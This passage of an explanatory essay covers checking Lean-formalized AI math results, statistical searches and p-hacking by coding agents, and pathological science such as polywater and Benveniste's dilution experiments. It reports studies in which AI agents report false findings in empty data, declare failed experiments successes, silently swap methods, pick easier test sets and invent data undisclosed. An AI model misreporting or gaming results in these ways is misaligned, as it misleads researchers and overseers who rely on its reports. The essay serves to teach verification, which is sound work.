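4. Lean accepts the theorem only if every step passes.

The kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, so reasoning that looks plausible but is invalid fails at the third step. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a commentary on the ten results OpenAI released in August 2026, describes this as moving trust from the proof's producer to its checker.

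Until recently, formalizing a proof took so much work that few people did it for new research. One mathematician helped run a 2025 summer school on formalizing class field theory, an area of number theory with very long proofs, in Lean. In a post quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, this mathematician recalls that formalizing the harder, global half of the theory then "seemed like a fantasy", and describes revising that view in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments for the August results also wrote all ten Lean versions.

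### What a person still has to read

Lean's kernel certifies that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A person has to decide whether this is the statement in the announcement. The two can easily differ. For example, when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0 by default, not a negative number.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and the difference of two natural numbers must also be a natural number, so Lean sets 0 − 1 equal to 0. If someone declares n to be a natural number and states that n − 1 is less than n, the formal statement is false at n = 0, where it becomes 0 < 0. Other simple statements go wrong in the same way.

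| Statement | In ordinary arithmetic | In Lean, for natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| n − 1 is less than n | Always true | False at 0 |
| (n − 1) + 1 equals n | Always true | False at 0, where the left side is 1 |
| n − 5 is never negative | False when n is below 5 | Always true, because 2 − 5 is 0 |

In the first two rows, a model could correctly disprove the formal version, and its user could then announce that a true statement is false. In the third, the model could prove the formal version of a false statement. In each case Lean checks the proof correctly, but the translation is wrong. Declaring n to be an integer, so that 0 − 1 is −1, fixes all three.

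Division can cause worse errors. Lean rounds the result down when dividing natural numbers, so 1/6 is 0. If someone wrote the fractions in Erdős's Problem 1051 with natural-number division, every fraction below 1 would become 0. The sum would then be a whole number, and a model could take just a few lines to "refute" the claim that it is irrational.

A formal definition can also accidentally require something impossible, so that nothing fits it. Lean will then accept a proof of any claim about all objects that fit the definition, just as it is true that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. The remedy is to ask for a Lean proof that a familiar example fits the definition and that a familiar non-example doesn't.

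The remaining problems are gaps in the proof, and Lean's `#print axioms` command can find most of them. Followed by the theorem's name, it lists everything the proof assumes. According to noze, Mathlib rests on three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other axiom on the list is something the author assumed without proof. If the author used the placeholder `sorry` for an unproved step, Lean gives a warning but lets the author build on that step, and the list includes `sorryAx`. Another thing to look for is `native_decide`, which hands part of the checking to Lean's compiler. It does not make a proof wrong, but the reader then has to trust a much larger program than the kernel.

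These checks require reading only the final statement and any definitions in it that do not come from Mathlib, not the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. A good way to compare the statement and definitions with the announcement is to ask a Lean user who has not seen it to translate them into plain English. Ideally, someone other than the prover writes the formal statement before the work begins. In the September 2026 test on 68 Erdős conjectures, each model received the conjecture already stated in Lean, so it could not substitute an easier one.

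### A refutation that no trial run could test

The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 needed the more laborious checks. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps.

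OpenAI's model found an algorithm that breaks this limit. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a constant and some less important factors, the algorithm takes 2^(n × (log log n)/√(log n)) steps. The fraction shrinks toward zero as n grows, so for large enough n the exponent falls below cn, however small c is.

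But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is still 0.97 for a formula with a million variables. It falls to 0.13 only when the number of variables has 3,011 digits. No computer could run the algorithm on a case large enough to show the effect, so testing small cases was useless and the claim could be checked only through its proof.

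OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof with its paper. According to Fortnow, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound. That bound still refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who cites the paper's exact formula is relying on an argument that Lean has not verified. Anthropic soon released its own refutation of the hypothesis.

OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof. The *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, sent to theoretical computer scientists before the release, called the result a "claimed refutation". By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a shorter, simpler proof with a weaker bound. Fortnow had not checked the original but thought it "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". A still simpler proof, described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), appeared a month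 later.

The shorter proofs provide a check that a second run of Lean would not. To simplify an argument, a specialist has to work out which steps it needs, and a false step is hard to miss once the unnecessary ones are removed. The specialist also starts from the hypothesis as people in the field understand it, and would probably notice if the Lean statement differed. Something similar happened with the unit distance counterexample in May. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI privately asked Daniel Litt, Will Sawin, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians to check the proof, and that Sawin later improved the construction.

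### 722 manuscripts and a wrong sign

Few results get close attention. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, so roughly nine in ten problems produced nothing that OpenAI published. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Even if each manuscript took only a week to check, one specialist would need almost fourteen years to check them all.

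OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one manuscript contained a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. One of the three withdrawn manuscripts concerned Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry.

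A reader who assumed the construction was correct could have checked every line of the two dependent papers and found nothing wrong. The three seemingly separate results all depended on one calculation. So before trusting a manuscript from a large release, it helps to list the other new results it assumes. Lean does this automatically. If a proof uses an unproved result from another file, its list of axioms will include `sorryAx` or an extra axiom.

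Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only the errors found within a day, when hardly anyone had had time to read the papers, so it should not be taken as the error rate. It is unclear how many papers OpenAI has corrected or withdrawn since then, although it keeps a public change log with the manuscripts.

It is also unclear how many of the 722 had passed a formal check, because OpenAI's announcement said only that it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. The notes with the manuscripts warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). In *Open No More* (2026), written the day after the release, Fortnow marked two of the most famous results as formalized in Lean. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and the other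 was a faster way to multiply matrices. A third famous result, on removing randomness from algorithms that use very little memory, had no such mark.

The manuscripts in the release are therefore not all equally reliable. If a manuscript has a Lean version, a reader mostly needs to check that the formal statement matches the paper's. If it has none, it could still contain a sign error like the one on 7 October, so anyone who wants to build on the result should first have a specialist work through the argument or have it formalized. In both cases, it is worth checking the change log on the day one cites the paper.

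## Check a small effect found in data or by computation

A published statistical result usually leaves out the analyses its author tried and dropped, whereas a published proof contains every step its conclusion depends on. Someone who reads that a training programme raised earnings, with a p-value of 0.03, can check the calculation and still not know whether it was the only one the author ran or the best of two hundred. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there is no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so one test in twenty will be significant even when there is no effect. That error rate is tolerable if the author ran only one test.

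Most datasets can be analyzed in many ways. The analyst has to choose an outcome, whom to leave out, and which other differences between people to adjust for. Ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 possible analyses, many of which may be reasonable. Specification search, or p-hacking, means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. It used to take weeks, which limited how much of it anyone did. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had coding agents each fit 100 statistical models to the same data. Each agent took about 15 minutes, or about 400 models an hour, and cost about $1.68.

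### What twenty tries do to a significant result

If an effect does not exist, a single analysis has a 95% chance of finding nothing. The chance that twenty independent analyses all find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. For 100 analyses, it is over 99%.

How much this damages a reported finding depends on the starting odds. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and each test has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect 80% of the time. They will get 80 correct significant results, plus 45 false ones from the 900 false hypotheses. A significant result is then right 80 times in 125, or 64% of the time. (It is a coincidence that this is also 64%.)

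If an agent runs 20 independent analyses of each hypothesis and reports the best, it will find practically all of the 100 real effects, but also about 577 that do not exist. Only about 15% of its significant results are then real effects, and the likelihood ratio falls from 16 (80/5) to about 1.6 (100/64).

| Analyses tried | Chance of a false positive if there is no effect | Chance that a significant best result is right | Corrected threshold for p |
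|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 33% | 0.01 |
| 20 | 64% | 15% | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% | 0.0005 |

After 100 analyses, the result's chance of being right is back to the original 10%, so the announcement is almost no evidence that the result is right.

The last column shows the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of analyses. Twenty independent tests at a threshold of 0.0025 have a combined false positive rate of just under 5%. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks for research agents, includes a task in which a supervisor orders the agent to report one significant experiment, with p = 0.031, and suppress eleven others. The corrected threshold for twelve experiments is 0.0042, so the result is not significant. If none of the twelve effects existed, there would be a 31% chance of at least one p-value that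 low.

The correction makes real effects harder to detect. A test with 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold has only about 41% power at 0.0025. Searching through pointless analyses can therefore make researchers miss a real effect as well as find a false one.

Rough arithmetic is useful even when nobody reports how many comparisons were made. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, data on the behaviour of 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. Claude Code compared all pairs of variables and reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities, with p = 0.019 and a "clear gradient". If the dataset had only ten variables, there would be 45 pairs, and the smallest of 45 independent p-values averages about 0.02 if none of the variables are related. The strongest pattern in the data would then be about what chance alone would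 produce.

### Why a count of tests is not enough

Analyses of one dataset are not independent, because they share the same people and accidents of sampling. If the treated group happens to include more healthy people, its average working hours and earnings may both be higher, whether or not the analyst adjusts for age. With twenty nearly identical analyses, the chance of at least one false positive is little more than the 5% for a single test, and the Bonferroni correction is much too strict. With twenty analyses of unrelated outcomes, the chance is close to 64%. Most real searches fall between these two cases.

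A count of analyses can also be too low. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) explain in *Inference After Coding Agents* that it has to include analyses the agent would have reported if the data had looked different. Suppose an agent sees in a chart that young people did well and runs a single test, on young people. It would have tested older people if they had done well instead, so chance had more than one opportunity to produce a finding.

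They gave several agents a famous dataset on fast-food restaurants and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger had used the data in 1994 to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, reported a rise in employment with p = 0.027, counted 26 analyses, and corrected the p-value for them to 0.70. When it repeated the task on random parts of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the same evidence could look fairly good or worthless depending on how many analyses the agent happened to try.

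### Findings in data that contain none

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme to see how often agents report effects that do not exist. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half randomly assigned to the programme, and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and encouraged it to explore the data and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

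GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets. The rates for three stronger or comparable models were 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. The error arose because the agents chose their analyses after seeing the data. The programs they wrote worked correctly. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on thousands of new datasets with no effect, the programs gave significant results about 5% of the time, as they should. Testing eighteen independent outcomes would give at least one false positive in about 60% of datasets, so Luna must also have searched through subgroups or different adjustments to reach 98%.

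Simulated data can be unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the test with data from three published experiments. They either shuffled the record of who received the treatment or added a made-up treatment. Luna still reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

Three of the four models corrected nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests, and their median counts were between 312 and 378 tests. But the p-value the agents returned as the main finding was never the corrected one, and only 7% to 25% of the reports, depending on the model, gave the corrected p-value in the opening.

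*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes false findings caused by an analyst's lack of ability from those caused by pressure to find something. Better models mostly reduce the first kind. In the minimum wage test, two strong models reviewed Luna's repeated analyses and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound, yet Luna chose its original analysis more often when the p-value was low. These experiments do not show what agents do without pressure, because the prompt asked for a finding and honestly reporting none would have disappointed the person who wrote it.

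### Which requests make agents search

The results are more reassuring when the question is neutral. In an earlier study, 73 teams of researchers used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive, so researchers can disagree about one dataset even without AI. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times.

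Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of the human teams. But both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and most were too uncertain to rule out an effect of zero. Trying more models did not by itself lead the agents to claim more, since Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was right in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3.

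The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code now supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, and Codex in 5. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, with the significantly negative share rising from 19% to 26%, but it drew conclusions from them differently. Half of its conclusions under the neutral prompt quoted a rule it had written beforehand, such as requiring a significant effect on at least four of six outcomes, but only 2 of 20 did under the new prompt. A reader can catch this by looking for such a rule and comparing it with the table of estimates.

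In 2026, Asher and colleagues tested whether Claude Code and Codex p-hack. They ran 640 sessions on data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an open request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. But they complied when the prompt presented the search as responsible reporting of uncertainty and asked for the upper end of what reasonable analyses could show. Miao and colleagues report that hinting at the desired direction had only a modest effect.

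Miao and colleagues found a larger effect when they gave agents opposing beliefs. On the immigration data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents playing opponents of immigration tended to report that it reduced support for welfare, while those playing supporters tended to report the opposite. Some difference remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. In the logs, two agents with opposite beliefs got essentially the same negative estimate from a simple model. The opponent treated it as evidence, while the supporter blamed differences between countries and tried another model. Each objection was reasonable, but the agents produced the difference by objecting only to results they did not like, much as Barnes had kept or dropped his doubtful counts.

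This effect seems to have faded quickly. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that telling their agents to believe that immigration reduced support did not shift the overall estimates. But Luna, whose results did not change with its assigned beliefs, also found something in 97 of 99 empty datasets. A model's refusal to fake results therefore offers little protection when a researcher simply asks for a compelling finding, which hardly any researcher would consider cheating.

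People may be no better than agents. Miao and colleagues compared the human teams' results with 4,392 analyses that agents had produced and other agents had reviewed. Of the teams' significant results, 40% were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of those analyses, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. This somewhat favours the agents, because agents produced the analyses used for comparison, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that do not appear among them. The evidence for amplification is therefore mainly that agents make searching so easy, and it does not show that a given agent is less honest than a given researcher.

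### Failed experiments reported as successes

An agent may also misreport whether a computer experiment worked. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine learning idea into a paper with little human help. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code ran the experiments. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper showing that one method of detecting attempts to trick chatbots was unreliable. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted the paper.

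The agents repeatedly declared success when the results had plainly failed, and called ordinary work "the first ever paper" on its subject. Trehan and Chopra traced part of this to agents judging an experiment by an earlier agent's report files instead of the raw logs, so an optimistic summary at one stage became the evidence for the next. In one attempt, the planned method had completed only 1% of its training when the agent replaced it with a simpler one. Someone reading a paper from that run could have mistaken its numbers for results of the planned method, which had never really been tested. The agents also went ahead with a comparison when the standard method they were comparing against performed 95% below its known level.

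The researchers acknowledge that four attempts with 2025 models can't show how common these failures are, and they ran no controlled comparisons. But even in the successful attempt, a batch of meaningless output went unflagged until a person stepped in.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran more controlled tests on two systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. They asked the systems to choose four of 20 test sets. With no other information, The AI Scientist v2 took 18% of its choices from the easiest group. That share rose to 47% when it could also see the best previous score on each set, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list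 in 82% of its choices, which is a poor way to choose test sets but not an attempt to get a better score.

Both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or made up new data to save time, without mentioning it in the paper. The shortcuts may have had innocent reasons, but they would have misled readers about what the reported score measured.

### Get the log and rerun the code

The first check is to ask for the full log and the number of attempts, because flaws are hard to detect from the paper alone. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in the systems' work, it was right 51% of the time with only the paper, about the same as a coin toss, and 74% with the logs and code as well. Human readers have the same difficulty. Miao and colleagues showed summaries of 40 of their agents' analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field. In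 78% of them, a majority of reviewers found no major error, even though agents with opposite beliefs had written them.

The number of attempts should cover every run, prompt and person, including abandoned sessions. Counting the analyses in the log is best, since an agent's description of its own search can mislead. On the immigration data, Luna described trying further outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then picked the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". A claim fails this check if the log contains many more analyses than the paper mentions, or if the main outcome changed after the results came in. If there is no log, the p-value could be the best of any number of analyses, and several hundred is a realistic guess for an agent that was free to choose what to run.

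The next check is to rerun the code from the raw data on a machine without the author's other files. The check fails if the rerun doesn't reproduce the reported number, if rows are missing without explanation, or if the script starts from a cleaned file that nobody can rebuild. The person checking should also compare the method in the code with the one in the paper, which would have exposed the replaced method in Trehan and Chopra's experiment.

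A written description of the method is a poor substitute for the code. Alizadeh and colleagues asked two agents to reproduce 72 published figures from the original immigration paper. With the original code, both agents matched all 72. With only a description of the methods, they got about 1% or fewer exactly right, though they matched the direction and significance of roughly 70% to 80%. Much of the gap came from small decisions that the paper had not mentioned, such as how to handle 999,996, the survey's code for people who didn't report their income. An analyst who missed this would treat the code as an actual income. A slightly different number from a rewritten analysis therefore doesn't prove a mistake, but it is a reason to ask for the missing details.

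An agent can do the rerun if the request does not indicate which result is wanted. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), some tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right response was to report that. Claude Code reported the problem every time under a neutral prompt, but only 70% of the time when the prompt pushed for a particular result. Codex's rate fell from 90% to 60%.

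Rerunning the code catches mistakes and invented data, but it can't show whether the reported analysis was picked as the best of 200, because that analysis will still run correctly.

### Look for leaked answers

Data leakage can give a program a high score on a task it cannot do. Suppose a program is trained to recognise a disease from scans. It should be tested on patients whose scans were not in the training data. If scans of the same patient are in both the training and the test data, the program can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. Leakage can also come from a variable that reveals the answer, such as a record of treatment for the disease.

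Choosing between versions of a program by their test scores also leaks information, even if no version trains on the test data. If 100 programs guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they will average 50%, but the best will score about 54%. Luo and colleagues tested for this by giving each system five finished experiments and reversing the order of their test scores, but not their training or validation scores. Both systems tended to pick experiments with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor.

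They also checked whether programs were looking at the answers by secretly changing 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data to wrong ones. A program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would disagree with every wrong answer, so it could score at most 80% or 70%. Any program that did clearly better must have seen the answers. Neither system appeared to have cheated in this way. One Agent Laboratory run scored 71% where the limit was 70%, but the code showed that it had used only part of the test data, so luck could explain the extra point. On 500 cases, for example, luck alone commonly moves a score by two percentage points.

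Anyone can set this trap with a copy of the test data. A leak may also produce a score that seems too good for the difficulty of the task, or one that falls sharply when someone removes duplicates or a single suspicious variable. A language model may also have memorized the published answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 19% of its logs on the minimum wage data, so Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the names, years and scales and ran the model again. Its behaviour hardly changed, so memory was probably not why it had refrained from searching for a low p-value.

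### Test it on data the agent has never seen

Testing on new data can reveal that an effect came from the search, even when no log of the search exists. The person checking runs the chosen analysis once, unchanged, on data that played no part in choosing it. An effect produced by the search will usually disappear, as the agents' findings did when their programs ran on new datasets.

In the earlier example, the best of 20 analyses had a 15% chance of being right. If its result is significant again in a fresh test with 80% power, the odds rise by a factor of 16, which brings the chance to about 73%. If not, the chance falls below 4%. But a failed test is weaker evidence when the new dataset is small. In simulations where the employment programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the agents' programs detected an effect in only 68% of new datasets of the original size. Before treating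 a failed test as decisive, it helps to estimate how often a real effect of the claimed size would pass.

When new data are unavailable, someone can set aside part of the existing data, but must do so before the agent starts, because an agent with access to the whole folder may read all of it. The reserved data are good for only one test. If the analysis fails and the agent revises it and tries again, the agent is using the reserved data to search for the effect rather than to check it.

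### Run the search on shuffled data

Another check is to remove the effect from the data and see whether the agent still finds it. In a randomised trial, this means shuffling the labels that show who received the treatment. The outcomes and the relationships between them stay the same, but any remaining link to the treatment is due to chance.

Running only the final program on many shuffled copies of the data tests whether it calculates p-values correctly. If it gives a significant result in 20% of them instead of 5%, something is wrong with the calculation. This test can't show whether the agent searched through many analyses to find a significant result. Testing for that requires giving shuffled copies to a fresh agent with the original prompt and letting it choose its analysis again. Luna's programs would have passed the first test, but Luna failed the second, finding an effect 97% of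 the time. Even if Luna always found an effect when one was real, its report of a significant effect would have a likelihood ratio of only 100/97, or about 1.03, the same as the helpful model's praise in the earlier worked example.

The shuffled runs also give a fairer p-value. If 30 out of 100 produce a result at least as strong as the announced one, that p-value is about 0.3. At the price Miao and colleagues paid, 100 runs would cost $168.

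Shuffling has to respect how the data arose. If immigration levels vary by country, the labels have to move between whole countries, not between individual respondents. The agents may also notice inconsistencies. In early tests by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents spent time trying to reconcile the sample size with the description of the data, so the researchers began editing the description as well. Shuffling also cannot detect when another factor explains a link. If people who take vitamins are also richer, a link between vitamins and health will disappear in shuffled data even if wealth explains it.

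If the finding matters enough, a more exact method can be used that keeps the real data. Gunsilius and colleagues draw many smaller random samples and run the chosen analysis on each. They then give fresh agents some favourable samples, where the analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and some where it is higher. If the agents choose the analysis more often on the favourable samples, the method raises the original p-value accordingly. On the immigration data, Luna chose its original analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others. The correction multiplied its p-value by 2.42, from 0.0123 to about 0.030, so the result remained significant. In the simulated trials with no effect, the typical multiplier was 19, and the correction cut false findings from 98% to 5%. The method assumes that the agent behaves similarly on small and large samples, and it can take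 hundreds of runs or more.

### See whether the effect grows with its cause

The last check is whether the effect changes as its cause gets stronger, because the first of Langmuir's symptoms is an effect that stays the same. If a programme raises earnings, people who attended for a year should usually gain more than people who attended for a month. If a simulation shows that heat weakens a material, more heat should weaken it further until something else changes. A claim fails the check if the effect stays flat, varies with no pattern, or appears only at the one setting the author reported.

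The pattern has to come from new data or new settings. The "clear gradient" in Kucharski's example adds little to the original finding, because the statistic Claude Code used already measures how steadily one variable rises or falls with another. Picking the strongest of many such correlations almost guarantees a gradient, even in noise.

A real effect can also level off, as when a medicine has already reached its full effect, or appear only above a threshold. The author should say in advance what shape the curve should have and over what range. An explanation offered only after the curve comes out flat may be right, but the author must test it on another range before it can support the claim.

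## Decide what would refute the claim, then run that test

A claim can fail a test because it is false or because something went wrong with the test. Scientists who blame the test are often right, so a rule against doing so would throw out good work. A revision made after a failed test is legitimate if it makes a new prediction that could also fail, and ad hoc if it only explains the failure away.

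In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and calculated where it had to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot in 1846. Mercury strayed too, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the sun. Astronomers looked for decades without confirming it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Both proposals were legitimate, even though Vulcan didn't exist, because astronomers could test them by looking where the planets were supposed to be.

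Barnes could have turned his explanation that the tube was gassy into a revision of this kind by pumping out the tube and predicting that the peaks would return in a second blind test.

A rough calculation shows how often to accept faulty apparatus as an excuse for a failed test. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, it still fails the test one time in ten because of faulty apparatus, and if it is false, it fails 95 times in 100. One failure then lowers the chance that the claim is true to about 10%. A second failure, after someone has repaired the apparatus, lowers it to about 1%. It is therefore reasonable to blame the apparatus once and repeat the test. But if the author will excuse any failure, the test can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

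Explaining away a failed test does most harm in laboratory work, where researchers can nearly always blame a dirty flask or a bad batch. Anyone can reread a proof or rerun an analysis, but repeating an experiment takes materials and weeks of labour.

### Polywater and other people's dirty samples

In the early 1960s the Soviet researcher N. N. Fedyakin found that water condensing inside very thin glass tubes did not behave like ordinary water. He and Boris Derjaguin of the Soviet Academy of Sciences reported that it froze into a glass at −50°C, boiled near 300°C, and was denser and thicker than water. American researchers then measured its infrared spectrum, which shows the frequencies at which a molecule's bonds vibrate, and found that it looked nothing like water's. They concluded that the molecules had joined into a network of hexagons, and the substance became known as polywater.

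When Rousseau and his colleague Sergio Porto pointed a laser at a sample of polywater, it turned into black char, which suggested that it contained carbon. They also found sodium. Derjaguin had already given 25 samples to another Soviet chemist, V. L. Talrose, who found fatty substances in amounts comparable to the mass of the polywater. Derjaguin answered that only those 25 samples were contaminated.

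Rousseau had more samples analysed at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where managers were worried that polywater had seeped into the transatlantic telephone cables. Some samples were as much as 60% sodium. Polywater's supporters agreed that his samples were contaminated but said theirs were not.

This was plausible enough to test. It implied that a clean sample would show the same strange spectrum, and the supporters could have sent some of their own samples to a sceptical chemist to prove it. Instead, they kept exempting their own samples, which turned it into a way to protect their claim from refutation. Another chemical analysis would not have helped, because they could have exempted those samples too.

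Rousseau therefore tested the spectrum, which the supporters considered their best evidence. They said it came from vibrating oxygen and hydrogen atoms. Heavy water contains deuterium, which weighs about twice as much as the ordinary hydrogen it replaces. A bond behaves roughly like two weights on a spring, so heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, and replacing the hydrogen in an oxygen-hydrogen bond with deuterium should lower the frequency by about 27%. Polywater made from heavy water should have had a clearly different spectrum, but when Rousseau made some, its spectrum was identical to that of ordinary polywater.

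The old excuse that the sample was contaminated did not work here, because it would mean that contamination in his heavy-water sample had produced exactly the spectrum that was supposed to prove polywater existed.

To identify the dirt, he wrung the sweat from his T-shirt into a flask after a game of handball and measured its spectrum, which looked strikingly like polywater's. Organic matter had evidently condensed on the freshly drawn glass. Nearly all research on polywater stopped once he published this. He adds that people had reason to doubt polywater from the beginning because it was too easy to make. If ordinary water turned so readily into a more stable form, the oceans would have done so long ago.

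### The code on the ceiling

A chemist could test polywater by changing an ingredient, but in other experiments the weak point is the person taking the readings. In 1988 the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that an allergen still affected basophils, a type of white blood cell, after up to 120 successive tenfold dilutions. After 30 such dilutions, even a solution that began with 6 × 10²³ molecules of the allergen would almost certainly contain none. The researchers suggested that the water kept a kind of imprint of the allergen.

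An allergic reaction makes basophils release granules that a dye would otherwise stain red, so the researchers stained the cells and counted the red ones under a microscope. Only about one white blood cell in a hundred is a basophil, which made the counting difficult. According to Rousseau, when an untreated sample seemed to have reacted more than a treated one, the team attributed this to error and counted again. They did not recount the results they expected, so the recounting biased the results towards the effect.

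John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, visited the laboratory with the magician James Randi and Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific fraud. Science Frontiers reports that four of the experiment's seven runs gave a positive result and three a negative one. The three negative runs were the only ones in which nobody doing the counting knew which tubes held what. Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory* describes how Randi had wrapped the code for the tubes in foil, sealed it in an envelope and stuck it to the ceiling.

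If the blinding had made no difference, the chance that the three negatives would fall on exactly those three runs was one in 35. The visitors also found a sign of bias in the older notebooks. If someone counts 80 cells in one portion of a sample, the count for a second portion should differ by about ten on average, by chance. The laboratory's repeat counts agreed more closely than chance allows, except in the blind runs. A reader can check any set of repeated counts for this without visiting the laboratory.

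Benveniste called the visit a masquerade, partly because Randi had been doing magic tricks. The test was small, the conditions were tense, and the blind runs all came after the open ones, so fatigue could have affected the results. Later work is stronger evidence. Independent studies published in 1992 and 1993 found no effect. Madeleine Ennis's group reported one in 1999, but a test that the BBC arranged found none. Ennis replied that the BBC had not followed the group's protocol, which is a fair objection if a repeat with the right protocol then succeeds.

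The team could also test the claim without counting cells, by measuring the histamine that basophils release when they lose their granules. At high dilutions there was none. Rousseau says that Benveniste's group dropped this line of work and looked for a new theory instead. *Benveniste's Experiments Explained by a Non-Conventional Experimenter Effect*, published thirty years after the original paper, still proposed one. Such a theory only serves to save the original claim until its author names a result that would rule the theory out.

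### The blind test that Allison passed

Passing a blind test is strong evidence, but one false effect appears to have passed such a test. In 1927 the physicist Fred Allison, in Alabama, began identifying chemicals by shining light from a spark through a liquid inside a magnetic coil. A magnetic field rotates the direction in which polarised light vibrates, and Allison believed that each substance delayed this rotation by its own tiny amount. The observer slid a contact along a pair of wires until the flash looked dimmest and read off the position. Langmuir says the method could supposedly detect a delay of less than a billionth of a second. It led to hundreds of papers and to claims that Allison had discovered two new elements, alabamine and virginium, but he had found neither.

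The chemist Wendell Latimer bet a colleague ten dollars that Allison's method worked. He spent three weeks with Allison, built the apparatus in California and won the bet. He then published a report that he had detected tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He was right that tritium exists, but he told Langmuir that he could never get the experiment to work again and had no idea why.

The American Chemical Society eventually stopped accepting papers on the effect, with one later exception. Colleagues had prepared 20 or 30 solutions, labelled them secretly and given them to Allison, who identified every one. Luck can't explain that, because even with only two possible answers for each solution, someone guessing would get 20 right about once in a million attempts.

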